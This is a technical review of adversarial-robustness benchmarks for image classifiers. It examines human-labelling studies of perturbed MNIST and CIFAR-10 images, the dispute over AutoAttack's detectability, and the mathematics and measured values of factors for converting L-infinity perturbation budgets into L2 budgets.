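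A perturbation can also turn an image into a recognisable example of another class, even if the dataset contains no example like it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They point out that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an unlimited supply of such digits might not include the altered images.

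Robust accuracy counts a model as correct if it keeps the original label, so a model that still outputs "3" is scored as correct even when the perturbed image no longer shows a 3. Tramèr and colleagues call these images invariance adversarial examples, because the model's output stays the same when it should change. If the budget is too large, optimizing for high robust accuracy therefore trains models to be insensitive to real differences between classes.

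A better-chosen budget can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because changes of the same size can look very different to a viewer. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible. Because the two norms are equal, any L2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

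They also proved that an ideal distance measure, one that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a program could classify any new input correctly by storing one example of each class and finding the nearest.

### People's labels for perturbed MNIST digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether L∞ perturbations can change what people see. They drew 100 random images from the MNIST test set and looked for training images of other classes to use as targets. To find a close match, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training images. They then moved each test image towards its target as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

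Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a label other than the original.

| L∞ budget | Labels changed, automated method | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Confusion about the original digits can't explain these results. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

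The samples are small, so the rates are imprecise. A rate of 21 successes in 100 has a sampling error of about eight percentage points either way. The rates probably also understate the problem, because the automated method was a rough search that its designers had not tried to improve, and the results at 0.4 show how much a person could add to it. Images that became unreadable or divided the evaluators were not counted as successes, although they had also lost their original label. The customary budget of 0.3 therefore allows the true label to change on a substantial minority of MNIST digits, which breaks the rule meant to justify it.

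The study also casts doubt on the argument that a gap between blank and inked pixels keeps a digit readable. At a budget of 0.4 that gap is still about 0.2, so a thresholding program would recover the original digit. But for 88% of the hand-made images, most people saw a different digit.

Robust models did worse than ordinary ones on these images. Among the digits at 0.3 whose label people had changed, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time. The network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at 0.3, never did. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set would stay correct at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof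 is valid, but it guarantees only that the model keeps its answer, which was often wrong for these altered images.

A smaller budget reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist perturbations below 0.1 did worse on label-changing images than undefended models. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training helped, but models trained that way against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

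### People's labels for CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for the same problem on CIFAR-10. Their network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. They examined the 2,629 perturbed images it got wrong.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each perturbed image and rated their confidence high or low. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of those that fooled the network and 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network, which suggests the attack had produced a fairly clear picture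 of the wrong class. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

These results are consistent with the measured distances. The perturbed images lost their meaning even though none of them can lie halfway to a test image of another class, since half the smallest inter-class distance on CIFAR-10 is more than four times the budget.

The attack didn't cause all of the labellers' mistakes, because CIFAR images are tiny and the network's failures probably include many difficult ones. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore had the three people label the unperturbed versions as well. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images. But they always saw the attacked version first, so familiarity may have helped them with the clean one and exaggerated the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues also acknowledge that three labellers from the research team are a weak sample. There is good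 evidence that invalid images exist at 8/255, but the figure of 727 is only a rough estimate.

The number also depends on the network under attack, because AutoAttack searches for changes that fool that network rather than people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier ImageNet experiments in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An undefended network usually fails well before the attack has to alter anything a person would notice. As defences improve, attacks within the same budget therefore change the true label more often. Because the search targeted the network's errors, it also probably missed many label-changing perturbations, including any for the 7,371 images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

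Invalid images limit the score that a good model should reach. If people could correctly label all 7,371 of the perturbed images that the network got right, which Bartoldson and colleagues assumed but did not test, average human accuracy on the full perturbed set would be 90.46%. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%. The team also extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much data and computing power researchers used. This is close to the 90.46% estimate, but each figure depends on a strong assumption.

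### Larger budgets on CIFAR-10

Some researchers have trained or tested CIFAR-10 models at 16/255 and above. Evidence from human vision suggests a much lower limit than the one based on distances alone, which is about 34/255 and would allow even 32/255. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so an attacker with the larger budget can still use the 727 invalid images, along with any new ones.

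Tramèr and colleagues cite three earlier findings about larger perturbations. One study reported that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Another used changes of 32/255 to blend images of one CIFAR-10 class into another, though at least two groups had tried to train models to resist perturbations of that size. On ImageNet, which has a shower curtain class, a pattern of size 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size did not. None of these findings gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that lose their label at 16/255, so a low score at that budget could reflect a weak model or perturbations that changed the true label.

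### Are perturbations of 8/255 too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object to the 8/255 budget for a different reason. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, they argue that AutoAttack at this budget alters images so heavily that a simple program could detect almost every attack, which makes the benchmark unrealistic.

They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and trained a detector to tell attacked images from clean ones. The detector used a Fourier transform to measure how much of each colour channel was gradual variation and how much was fine detail. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classified the image from these measurements. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the detector caught all of AutoAttack's images. It missed 53% of the images from DeepFool and 43% of those from the Carlini–Wagner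 attack, both minimum-norm attacks.

This comparison reflects the size of the perturbations more than anything specific to AutoAttack. The detector also caught every image from FGSM and PGD, which use a fixed L∞ budget too. On an undefended network, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack can stop at much smaller changes, so they left fewer traces, as one would expect. However, Lorenz and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack tests at a range of budgets on ImageNet and on photographs of celebrities, and concluded that AutoAttack still altered the images too much at lower budgets.

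The detector made errors too. Its published scores imply that about 7% of the images it flagged on CIFAR-10 were clean. That share would be far higher in ordinary use, where attacked images are rare.

A program may also detect a change that a person can't see. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, found systematic changes only in the frequency measurements, with no obvious clues to the attack in the pixels themselves. Even a visible change can leave the true label the same, as a faint watermark across a photograph of a horse does. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack pushes images beyond reasonable class boundaries, but establishing that requires labels from people, such as those Bartoldson and colleagues collected, rather than a detector.

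Defenders of the benchmark can reply that the budget defines a formal test, and that perturbations within it need not be invisible. Croce and colleagues say they want a standardised measure that reflects the robustness of models as accurately as possible. For that purpose, a perturbation has to stay within the budget and preserve the label, but it doesn't have to evade a separate detector. If a system includes a detector, a fair test would let the attacker try to evade it, but the attacks that Lorenz and colleagues ran didn't take their detector into account. Similarly, Croce and colleagues invite attacks designed for a particular defence because testing with a standard attack alone may overestimate the defence's robustness.

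The reply answers the objection about detectability, but the benchmark still depends on labels staying unchanged, which the human studies call into question. The objection also still has some force when predicting how a deployed system would fare, since real attackers may have to avoid detection. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 comparison of image classifiers, repeats the objection and uses FGSM and PGD for its main results, partly because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all the models without special defences to below 10%. It still reports AutoAttack results for comparison and calls AutoAttack an important benchmark.

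## How is an L∞ budget converted into an L2 budget?

Researchers convert an L∞ budget into an L2 budget by multiplying it by a factor k, so that ε2 = k · ε∞. The perturbations permitted by an L∞ budget form a cube and those permitted by an L2 budget form a ball, so no value of k makes the two sets identical. A conversion rule can only make them agree in one respect, such as the length of the longest permitted perturbation or the volume of the set.

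Four conversion rules turn the CIFAR budget of 8/255 into L2 budgets between 0.84 and 1.74, and the MNIST budget of 0.3 into L2 budgets between 4.1 and 8.4. For both datasets, researchers usually use smaller L2 budgets than any of these rules give.

### Equal largest size: k = √d

The longest perturbations within an L∞ budget change every value by ε∞ and have an L2 length of √d · ε∞. Setting ε2 to this length gives k = √d, which is 28 for MNIST and 55.4 for CIFAR. These perturbations are the corners of the L∞ cube, so the L2 ball passes through every corner and is the smallest ball around the input that contains the whole cube.

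Every perturbation within the L∞ budget is therefore also within the L2 budget, but the reverse is not true. At ε∞ = 8/255 the rule gives ε2 = 1.74, which is enough to turn one CIFAR pixel from black to white.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the same factor, √d, in two ways. The first matches the typical change per pixel. If a perturbation has d entries of typical size a, its L2 norm is about a√d, so the L2 budget must be √d times the L∞ budget to allow changes of the same typical size.

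The second uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the L2 length of the image divided by that of the perturbation. If a CIFAR image has length 30 and the perturbation may be at most 5% as long, the L2 budget is 1.5. The longest perturbation within an L∞ budget has length ε∞√d, and √d is 55.4 for CIFAR, so the largest L∞ budget that stays within the same limit is ε∞ = 1.5/55.4 = 0.027. The ratio of the two budgets is again √d.

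Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that budgets scaled in this way could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception, but they say that finding a norm that accurately reflects perception would be a project in its own right. The suggestion is weak on its own, since the pasted pineapple and the invisible noise of Tramèr and colleagues had the same L2 norm.

The rule explains why an L2 budget has to grow with the size of the image. Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR image to 64 by 64 by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block, and enlarge a perturbation in the same way. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays the same, but its L2 norm doubles because every squared change now occurs four times. The number of input values, d, is also four times as large, so √d doubles too.

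The rule works less well when the extra values carry no information. Adding a blank border to an MNIST digit to make it 32 by 32 raises √d from 28 to 32. The L2 budget matched to an L∞ budget of 0.3 then rises from 8.4 to 9.6, although the digit is the same. Time series of different lengths raise a similar problem.

### Equal effect on a linear classifier: k = ‖w‖1/‖w‖2

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total. The weights form a vector w. To change the predicted class, an attacker must push the total past zero.

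As with the loss and its gradient, an L∞ budget lets the attacker shift the total by up to ε∞ · ‖w‖1, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights, and an L2 budget by up to ε2 · ‖w‖2. The two shifts are equal when

k = ε2/ε∞ = ‖w‖1/‖w‖2.

For the weights (3, 4), k = 7/5 = 1.4. An L∞ budget of 0.5 shifts the total by 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, and an L2 budget of 0.7 shifts it by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

Risse and colleagues prove that multiplying every L∞ budget on a linear classifier's robustness curve by this factor, k, gives exactly the L2 curve. They also prove that the same inputs fail at each L∞ budget and the corresponding L2 budget. Clipping can break this correspondence, because the proof assumes that the attacker may move values in any direction.

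The factor depends on the weights. If only one weight differs from zero, k = 1. If all the weights have the same absolute value, k = √d, as in the largest-size rule. For weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. ‖w‖1 is then about 0.80σd and ‖w‖2 is about σ√d, so

k ≈ √(2d/π) ≈ 0.80√d.

This gives a factor k of 22.3 for MNIST and 44.2 for CIFAR. The factor is smaller for a classifier that ignores part of the input. For example, k is about 16 if the classifier uses only 400 of the 784 MNIST pixels and its weights on those pixels are normally distributed.

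Two linear classifiers with different weights generally need different conversion factors. Risse and colleagues give an example of two classifiers that separate the same data perfectly and whose robustness curves cross in L2 but not in L∞. A single factor can't be right for both classifiers, because the curves would then cross in both norms or in neither.

The rule also holds approximately for deep networks, as long as the loss is close to linear. The gradient of the loss then replaces w, and k is the gradient's L1 norm divided by its L2 norm. Because the gradient changes from one input to the next, k does too.

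Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that in many common kinds of network, before training, the L2 norm of the gradient doesn't depend on the input dimension d, while the sum of its absolute entries grows in proportion to √d, and so does k. The result doesn't give the exact factor, and training changes the gradients, so the factor for a trained network has to be measured.

### Equal typical noise: k = √(d/3)

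Suppose a program adds random noise to an input, choosing each change independently and uniformly between −ε∞ and ε∞. The average squared change to one value is

(1/(2ε∞)) · ∫ t² dt, for t from −ε∞ to ε∞, = ε∞²/3.

The average squared length of the whole perturbation is d · ε∞²/3, so its typical length is √(d/3) · ε∞. The factor √(d/3) is 16.2 for MNIST and 32.0 for CIFAR.

With this many values, the length of the noise hardly varies. Its standard deviation is only about 0.26ε∞, however large d is. At 8/255 on CIFAR, the length averages 1.00, with a standard deviation of about 0.008.

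Drawing uniform noise is the same as picking a random point in the cube, so nearly all of the cube's volume lies about 58% as far from the center as the corners. The largest-size rule sets the L2 budget by the corners, which are very unusual points.

Attackers, however, look for unusual points. Before clipping, an FGSM perturbation usually lies at or near a corner of the L∞ ball. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also point out that the effects of an attack's changes add up across the input, whereas those of random noise tend to cancel. The noise rule is therefore natural for comparing random perturbations, but it isn't directly related to the damage an attack can do.

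The factor also depends on the kind of noise. If the program instead changed every value by exactly ε∞, up or down at random, every perturbation would have an L2 length of √d · ε∞, so the factor would be √d.

### Equal volume: k = (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d)

The cube has sides of length 2ε∞, so its volume is (2ε∞)^d. The volume of a ball of radius ε2 in d dimensions is

π^(d/2) · ε2^d / Γ(d/2 + 1).

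Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For even d, Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2. Setting the two volumes equal and taking the d-th root gives the factor above. In two dimensions, where the cube is a square and the ball a circle, Γ(2) = 1 and k = 2/√π ≈ 1.13. A circle of that radius has an area of 4, the same as a square with sides of 2.

For large d, Stirling's approximation to the factorial gives

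k ≈ √(2d/(πe)) ≈ 0.484√d.

The exact factors are 13.6 for MNIST and 26.9 for CIFAR, less than 1% above this approximation. A program should calculate them with the logarithm of the gamma function, because the factorials are too large for ordinary floating-point numbers.

In high dimensions, an L2 ball and an L∞ cube of equal volume barely overlap. At 8/255 on CIFAR, the ball has a radius of 0.84, while almost all of the cube's volume lies at a distance close to 1.00 from the center, and so outside the ball. A random point in the ball exceeds the L∞ limit at about 4% of its values, or roughly 120 of the 3,072.

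### The converted budgets and the customary ones

The table applies the four rules to customary L∞ budgets. The row for a linear classifier assumes normally distributed weights.

| What the rule makes equal | k | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR, 2/255 | CIFAR, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest size | √d | 2.80 | 8.40 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| Effect on a linear classifier | √(2d/π) | 2.23 | 6.70 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
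| Typical uniform noise | √(d/3) | 1.62 | 4.85 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Volume | about √(2d/(πe)) | 1.36 | 4.09 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Customary L2 budget | – | 0.3 | 0.3 or 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The customary L2 budgets are smaller than those every rule gives. On CIFAR, 0.5 is 16 times 8/255, while the smallest conversion factor in the table is 26.9. An L2 budget of 0.5 matches an L∞ budget of 2.3/255 by largest size, 2.9/255 by effect on a linear classifier, 4.0/255 by typical noise and 4.7/255 by volume. By all four rules, RobustBench's L2 budget on CIFAR is smaller than its L∞ budget. Croce and colleagues never presented the two as a matched pair, so this is not a criticism of 0.5 as an L2 budget.

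The gap is wider on MNIST, where an L2 budget of 0.3 and an L∞ budget of 0.3 give k = 1. The L2 ball then fits entirely inside the L∞ cube, so the L∞ attacker can make every perturbation the L2 attacker can.

The value of 1.5 comes from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which estimates how robust a classifier with a given error rate could be at best. The paper compares its MNIST estimates with published models at 0.3 in L∞ and 1.5 in L2, so the L2 budget is only 5 times the L∞ budget. The largest L2 budgets that Mądry and colleagues tested on MNIST, near 4.5, do fall among the converted values for 0.3.

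Converting the L∞ budget of 0.3 to L2 may not be sensible on MNIST. The closest two digits of different classes that Risse and colleagues found are 3.03 apart in L2, and all four converted budgets exceed this distance, so an attacker with any of them could turn one of these digits into the other. The original budget doesn't allow this, because the smallest L∞ distance between classes is 0.88.

The difference arises because an L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in fewer pixels. An L2 budget of 4.09 is enough to flip 16 pixels completely between blank and ink, and 8.4 is enough to flip 70, but an L∞ budget of 0.3 is too small to flip any.

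Forced errors begin when the L2 budget reaches half the smallest measured L2 distance. At the smaller MNIST budget of 0.1, only the equal-volume value of 1.36 is below that threshold. On CIFAR, where the threshold is 1.81, even the largest converted value for 8/255 is just below it, at 1.74.

### How clipping changes the factors on MNIST

The four derivations ignore the limits of the pixel range. This matters little on CIFAR if few colour values are close to 0 or 1, but it matters on MNIST, where most pixels are.

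Suppose every MNIST pixel is exactly 0 or 1, so that each can move in only one direction. At ε∞ = 0.3, the rules change as follows:

- The longest valid perturbation moves every pixel inwards by 0.3, so its length is still 8.4.
- For a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, the helpful direction is blocked at about half of the pixels. The factor falls from √(2d/π) to about √(d/π), and the L2 budget from 6.7 to 4.7.
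- Clipping cancels about half of the random noise, so the factor falls from √(d/3) to √(d/6), and the L2 budget from 4.9 to 3.4.
- The valid part of the cube has 1/2^d of the original volume, and so, very nearly, does the valid part of the ball. The equal-volume budget therefore stays at 4.1.

The smallest converted budget is now 3.4 instead of 4.1. All the converted budgets still exceed the distance of 3.03 between the closest digits and the customary L2 budgets of 0.3 and 1.5.

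### Where the CIFAR budget of 36/255 came from

Wong and colleagues trained networks whose robustness they could prove, first for L∞ budgets and then for L2 budgets. They chose each L2 budget so that the ball would have approximately the same volume as the L∞ cube, using the conversion

k = √(d/π),

which they described as "an overapproximation within a constant factor". From 0.1 on MNIST they obtained 1.58, and from 2/255 on CIFAR-10 they obtained 36/255, or 0.141.

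The MNIST figure follows from the formula with d = 784. The CIFAR figure does not follow with d = 3,072:

| Dataset | ε∞ | d | √(d/π) · ε∞ | L2 budget in Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 784 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 3,072 | 62.5/255 (0.245) | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 1,024 | 36.1/255 (0.142) | 36/255 |

A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, each with three colour values. Wong and colleagues probably counted pixels and left out the colour channels. They don't state which d they used, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. The MNIST figure doesn't help to confirm it, because greyscale images have one value per pixel and both ways of counting give the same d.

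Mahloujifar and colleagues later applied the same formula to CIFAR-10, citing Wong and colleagues, and obtained L2 budgets of 0.2453 for 2/255, 0.4905 for 4/255 and 0.9810 for 8/255. These figures require d = 3,072. The two papers' L2 budgets for 2/255 therefore differ by a factor of about √3, or 1.7, even though both use the same formula.

The omission more than cancels the overestimate that Wong and colleagues expected from their formula. With all 3,072 values, the exact equal-volume L2 budget for an L∞ budget of 2/255 is 53.7/255, so 36/255 is a third too small. Any later paper that takes 36/255 as the volume match for 2/255 has the same discrepancy. The number is still usable as an L2 budget, and it doesn't distort a comparison between two models that were both tested at 36/255.

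Counting pixels instead of colour values also lowers the exact equal-volume budget for 8/255 to 0.49, which is close to the customary 0.5, perhaps by coincidence.

### How far √(d/π) is from equal volume

Even with the right d, √(d/π) only roughly matches the volumes. Wong and colleagues give no derivation, but a simple bound leads to almost the same formula. The factorial of d/2 is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d/2, whose average is about d/4. Replacing every number in a product of positive numbers with their average never makes the product smaller, so the d-th root of the factorial is at most about √(d/4). Putting this into the exact formula gives a k of at most about √(d/π), which is why the simple formula overestimates k.

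The formula overestimates the radius by a constant factor, as Wong and colleagues say. This factor approaches √(e/2), or about 1.17, for large d. On MNIST, the formula gives a k of 15.8 instead of 13.6, which is 16% too large.

The error is much larger in volume, though, because the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. The MNIST ball's volume is too large by a factor of 1.16^784, or about 10^50. For CIFAR, with all 3,072 values, the factor is about 10^203.

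In 784 dimensions, a rounding difference of 1% in the radius changes the volume by a factor of more than 2,000. A budget that is 16% too large increases the volume by a factor of about 10^50, but it lets the attacker perturb the input only 16% further. This sensitivity is a reason to doubt that matching volumes is useful.

The factor √(d/π) is much closer to the noise rule than to the volume rule. It is about 0.564√d, 2% less than the noise rule's √(d/3), which is about 0.577√d. The budget of 0.981 that Mahloujifar and colleagues matched to 8/255 is therefore close to the typical length of uniform noise at 8/255, which is 1.00.

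Budgets matched by this formula gave unequal results in both papers. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues proved an error rate of at most 3.1% for their best network or combination of networks at an L∞ budget of 0.1, but at an L2 budget of 1.58 their best bound was 24.4%. On CIFAR-10, where the L2 budget was relatively smaller, the bounds were closer, at 36.4% in L∞ and 41.4% in L2. The L2 bounds could be higher partly because the proofs were looser in that norm.

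Mahloujifar and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. They imagined a classifier that gets about 5% of images wrong, and searched for the set of errors with the fewest neighbours, meaning other images within the budget of an image in the set. Fewer neighbours would make the classifier more robust. At 8/255 in L∞, the best set they found on CIFAR-10 covered 5.94% of test images, or 18.13% with its neighbours. At 0.981 in L2, the figures were 5.12% and 6.56%. But they searched for differently shaped sets in the two norms, which may account for part of the difference.

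### The √d rule in published attacks

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used the largest-size rule to set the budget for L2 attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Their attack resembles PGD but carries part of each earlier gradient step into the next, which helps perturbations made for one network fool others. Their L∞ budget was 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and their L2 budget was 16√N, the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes each of the N input values by 16.

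For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for the attacked networks, N is 268,203 and the L2 budget is about 8,286. On the 0-to-1 scale this is 32.5, which is 65 times the usual CIFAR budget. Most of the difference comes from the larger images, and the rest from the larger L∞ budget and the choice of conversion rule.

Dong and colleagues attacked six networks together and then tried the altered images on a seventh that they had held out. They used 1,000 images that all seven networks had first classified correctly. Three of the seven networks had been trained to resist attacks, using adversarial examples made for several models, including the network itself. When one of these three was held out, the success rates of the momentum attack were as follows:

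| Held-out network | L∞ budget 16 | L2 budget 16√N |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, examples from three models | 37.6% | 59.8% |
| Inception v3, examples from four models | 40.3% | 66.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 23.3% | 56.4% |

The success rate was above 99% in both norms on the six networks attacked directly, which left almost no room for a difference. The L2 rates were higher on the held-out networks, as one would expect given that the L2 ball contains the whole L∞ cube and much more. But the budget may not be the only cause. The L2 attack also follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, which could affect how well a perturbation transfers to another network.

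McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used the rule outside classification in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*. They studied models that predict how strongly parts of the human visual system respond to a picture, and measured how far a small perturbation could shift the prediction. Most of their results use an L2 budget of 5, which a pilot experiment had suggested was too small for people to notice. They repeated the analyses with an L∞ budget of 3/255.

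To relate the two, they multiplied 3/255 by √(224 · 224 · 3), the square root of the number of values in their images, and gave the result as about 5. The product is closer to 4.56, so their L2 budget was about 10% larger than the rule requires. The pilot result doesn't necessarily apply to the L∞ budget, since perturbations of similar length can differ in how visible they are.

McNeal and Ratan Murty report that results under the two norms had a correlation of 0.97 across voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that a scanner measures. The order of the models by sensitivity differed slightly. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on the details of the attack, and the correlation supports this. But the correlation doesn't show that the two budgets had equally large effects, because it would be just as high if every shift had been twice as large under the L2 budget as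 under the L∞ budget.

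## Does a matched pair of budgets make two attacks equally strong?

No conversion rule makes an L2 attack and an L∞ attack equally strong on every model. In measurements on six networks, the factor k that would make them equally strong ranged from about 3.4 to 37. Two MNIST networks with the same design differed more than fourfold in k because of their training. The √d rule's one sound use is to turn a proof of robustness in L2 into a weaker guarantee in L∞.

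### How much the equal-volume sets overlap

The equal-volume rule gives both attackers equally large sets of perturbations to choose from, which looks fair. But Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) proved in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* that the two sets overlap less and less as d grows. In two dimensions, a circle and a square of equal area share about 91% of that area. In the dimensions of MNIST and CIFAR, the ball and the cube share almost none of their volume.

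The shared fraction is the same at every budget, so the reason can be shown with an L∞ budget of 1, where the arithmetic is simplest. As in the noise rule, the squared length of a random point in the MNIST cube averages 784/3, or about 261, with a standard deviation of about 8. The L2 ball of equal volume has a radius of 13.6, so it contains only points whose squared length is below 185, which is nine standard deviations below the average. On CIFAR, the corresponding limit is 18 standard deviations below the average.

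Araujo and colleagues report upper bounds on the shared fraction of 10^-144 for MNIST and 10^-578 for CIFAR. These bounds can't be right, because a direct calculation puts the true fractions near 10^-21 and 10^-81, which are far larger. The formula in their proof gives bounds of about 10^-3 and 10^-13. The error doesn't affect their main point, because the true fractions are also practically zero.

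However, the overlap describes random perturbations, and attackers don't choose perturbations at random. A model could resist nearly every perturbation in the ball and still fail on the few that an attack finds. Training on L∞ attacks could also help a model resist L2 attacks, even though the two sets barely overlap.

### Equal-volume budgets on trained networks

Araujo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with budgets that give the two norm balls equal volume, about 0.03 in L∞ and 0.8 in L2. They used PGD in each norm to attack an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones.

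| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under L∞ attack | Under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 85% | 37% | 52% |

The L2 attack did more damage than the L∞ attack to the network trained in L∞, but less to the network trained in L2, so neither attack was stronger overall. The results for the ordinary network don't show which attack is stronger, because both reduced its accuracy to zero and would have done so at much smaller budgets.

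The results also show that overlap is a poor guide to how well a defence against one norm protects against the other. Araujo and colleagues call the L2 robustness that a network gains from L∞ training "almost null", yet their L∞-trained network still classified 37% of images correctly under the L2 attack. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because PGD can miss L2 perturbations that fool such networks. On a different L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, at an L2 budget of 1, Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 33.8% with PGD but 21.4% with FAB. Even so, the true accuracy of Araujo and colleagues' network is unlikely to be close to zero.

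The perturbations differed as the geometry suggests. On the ordinary network, the L∞ attack produced perturbations with an average L2 length of 1.40, well over the L2 budget. The L2 attack's largest change to a single value averaged 0.075, more than twice the L∞ budget. On the L∞-trained network, this average rose to 0.200, although the L2 length stayed the same. The training had made the network resistant to small changes spread across the image, so the L2 attack put more of its budget into a few values.

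### Measuring the factor

A more direct test measures how large a perturbation must be in each norm before a model fails. Croce and Hein ran FAB, their minimum-norm attack, on three networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. For each network, they report the average size of the smallest adversarial perturbations FAB found for images the network originally classified correctly. Dividing the L2 average by the L∞ average gives the factor k at which the two attacks are about equally strong on that network.

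| Network | Average L∞ norm | Average L2 norm | k | Range of k allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.066 | 1.00 | 15.2 | 15.0–15.3 |
| MNIST, trained in L∞ | 0.326 | 1.12 | 3.4 | 3.4–3.5 |
| MNIST, trained in L2 | 0.170 | 2.24 | 13.2 | 13.1–13.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.006 | 0.21 | 35 | 31.5–39.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in L∞ | 0.024 | 0.73 | 30.4 | 29.6–31.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in L2 | 0.019 | 0.70 | 36.8 | 35.6–38.1 |

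The last column matters most for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its L∞ average has only one significant digit, so k could be as low as 31.5 or as high as 39.1. The order of the two trained CIFAR-10 networks is not in doubt, because their ranges don't overlap.

Five of the six measured factors are fairly close to the noise rule, √(d/3), which gives 16.2 for MNIST and 32.0 for CIFAR. The largest-size rule gives 28 and 55.4, far above every measured value. √(d/3) is therefore a reasonable rough conversion for an ordinary network. But the rule's derivation doesn't involve attacks, so the agreement may be a coincidence, and five networks are too few to rely on.

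The public MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, trained in L∞ at a budget of 0.3, is the exception. Its factor is nearly five times smaller than the noise rule's. Training raised the average L∞ perturbation from the ordinary network's 0.066 to 0.326, but the average L2 perturbation only from 1.00 to 1.12. Thresholding would explain this. If the network ignores changes below about 0.3, an L∞ attacker must exceed that amount, but an L2 attacker can do so at a few pixels and leave the rest alone. An L2 perturbation of 1.12 is enough to change 11 pixels by 0.33 each.

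The measured factor also depends on the attack. DeepFool, which is faster and less precise than FAB, found average perturbations of 0.508 in L∞ and 4.95 in L2 on the same network, a factor of 9.7 instead of FAB's 3.4. On the other five networks, DeepFool's factors are close to FAB's. FAB can also miss the smallest perturbation, so a better attack could change the estimated factors in the table.

### Is L2 0.5 as hard a test as L∞ 8/255?

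On the CIFAR-10 networks with published results at both budgets, an L2 budget of 0.5 is clearly the milder test. The first two rows below come from Croce and Hein's tests with FAB. The third comes from their 2022 paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, in which they attacked a ResNet-18, a common image network, with stronger versions of PGD.

| Network | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
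|---|---|---|
| Trained in L∞, FAB | 23.3% | 48.2% |
| Trained in L2, FAB | 13.8% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-18 trained in L∞ | 48.1% | 59.8% |

This agrees with all four conversion rules, which turn 8/255 into L2 budgets well above 0.5. The first two networks were almost equally accurate at the L2 budget but nearly ten percentage points apart at the L∞ budget, so a result in one norm can't replace a result in the other.

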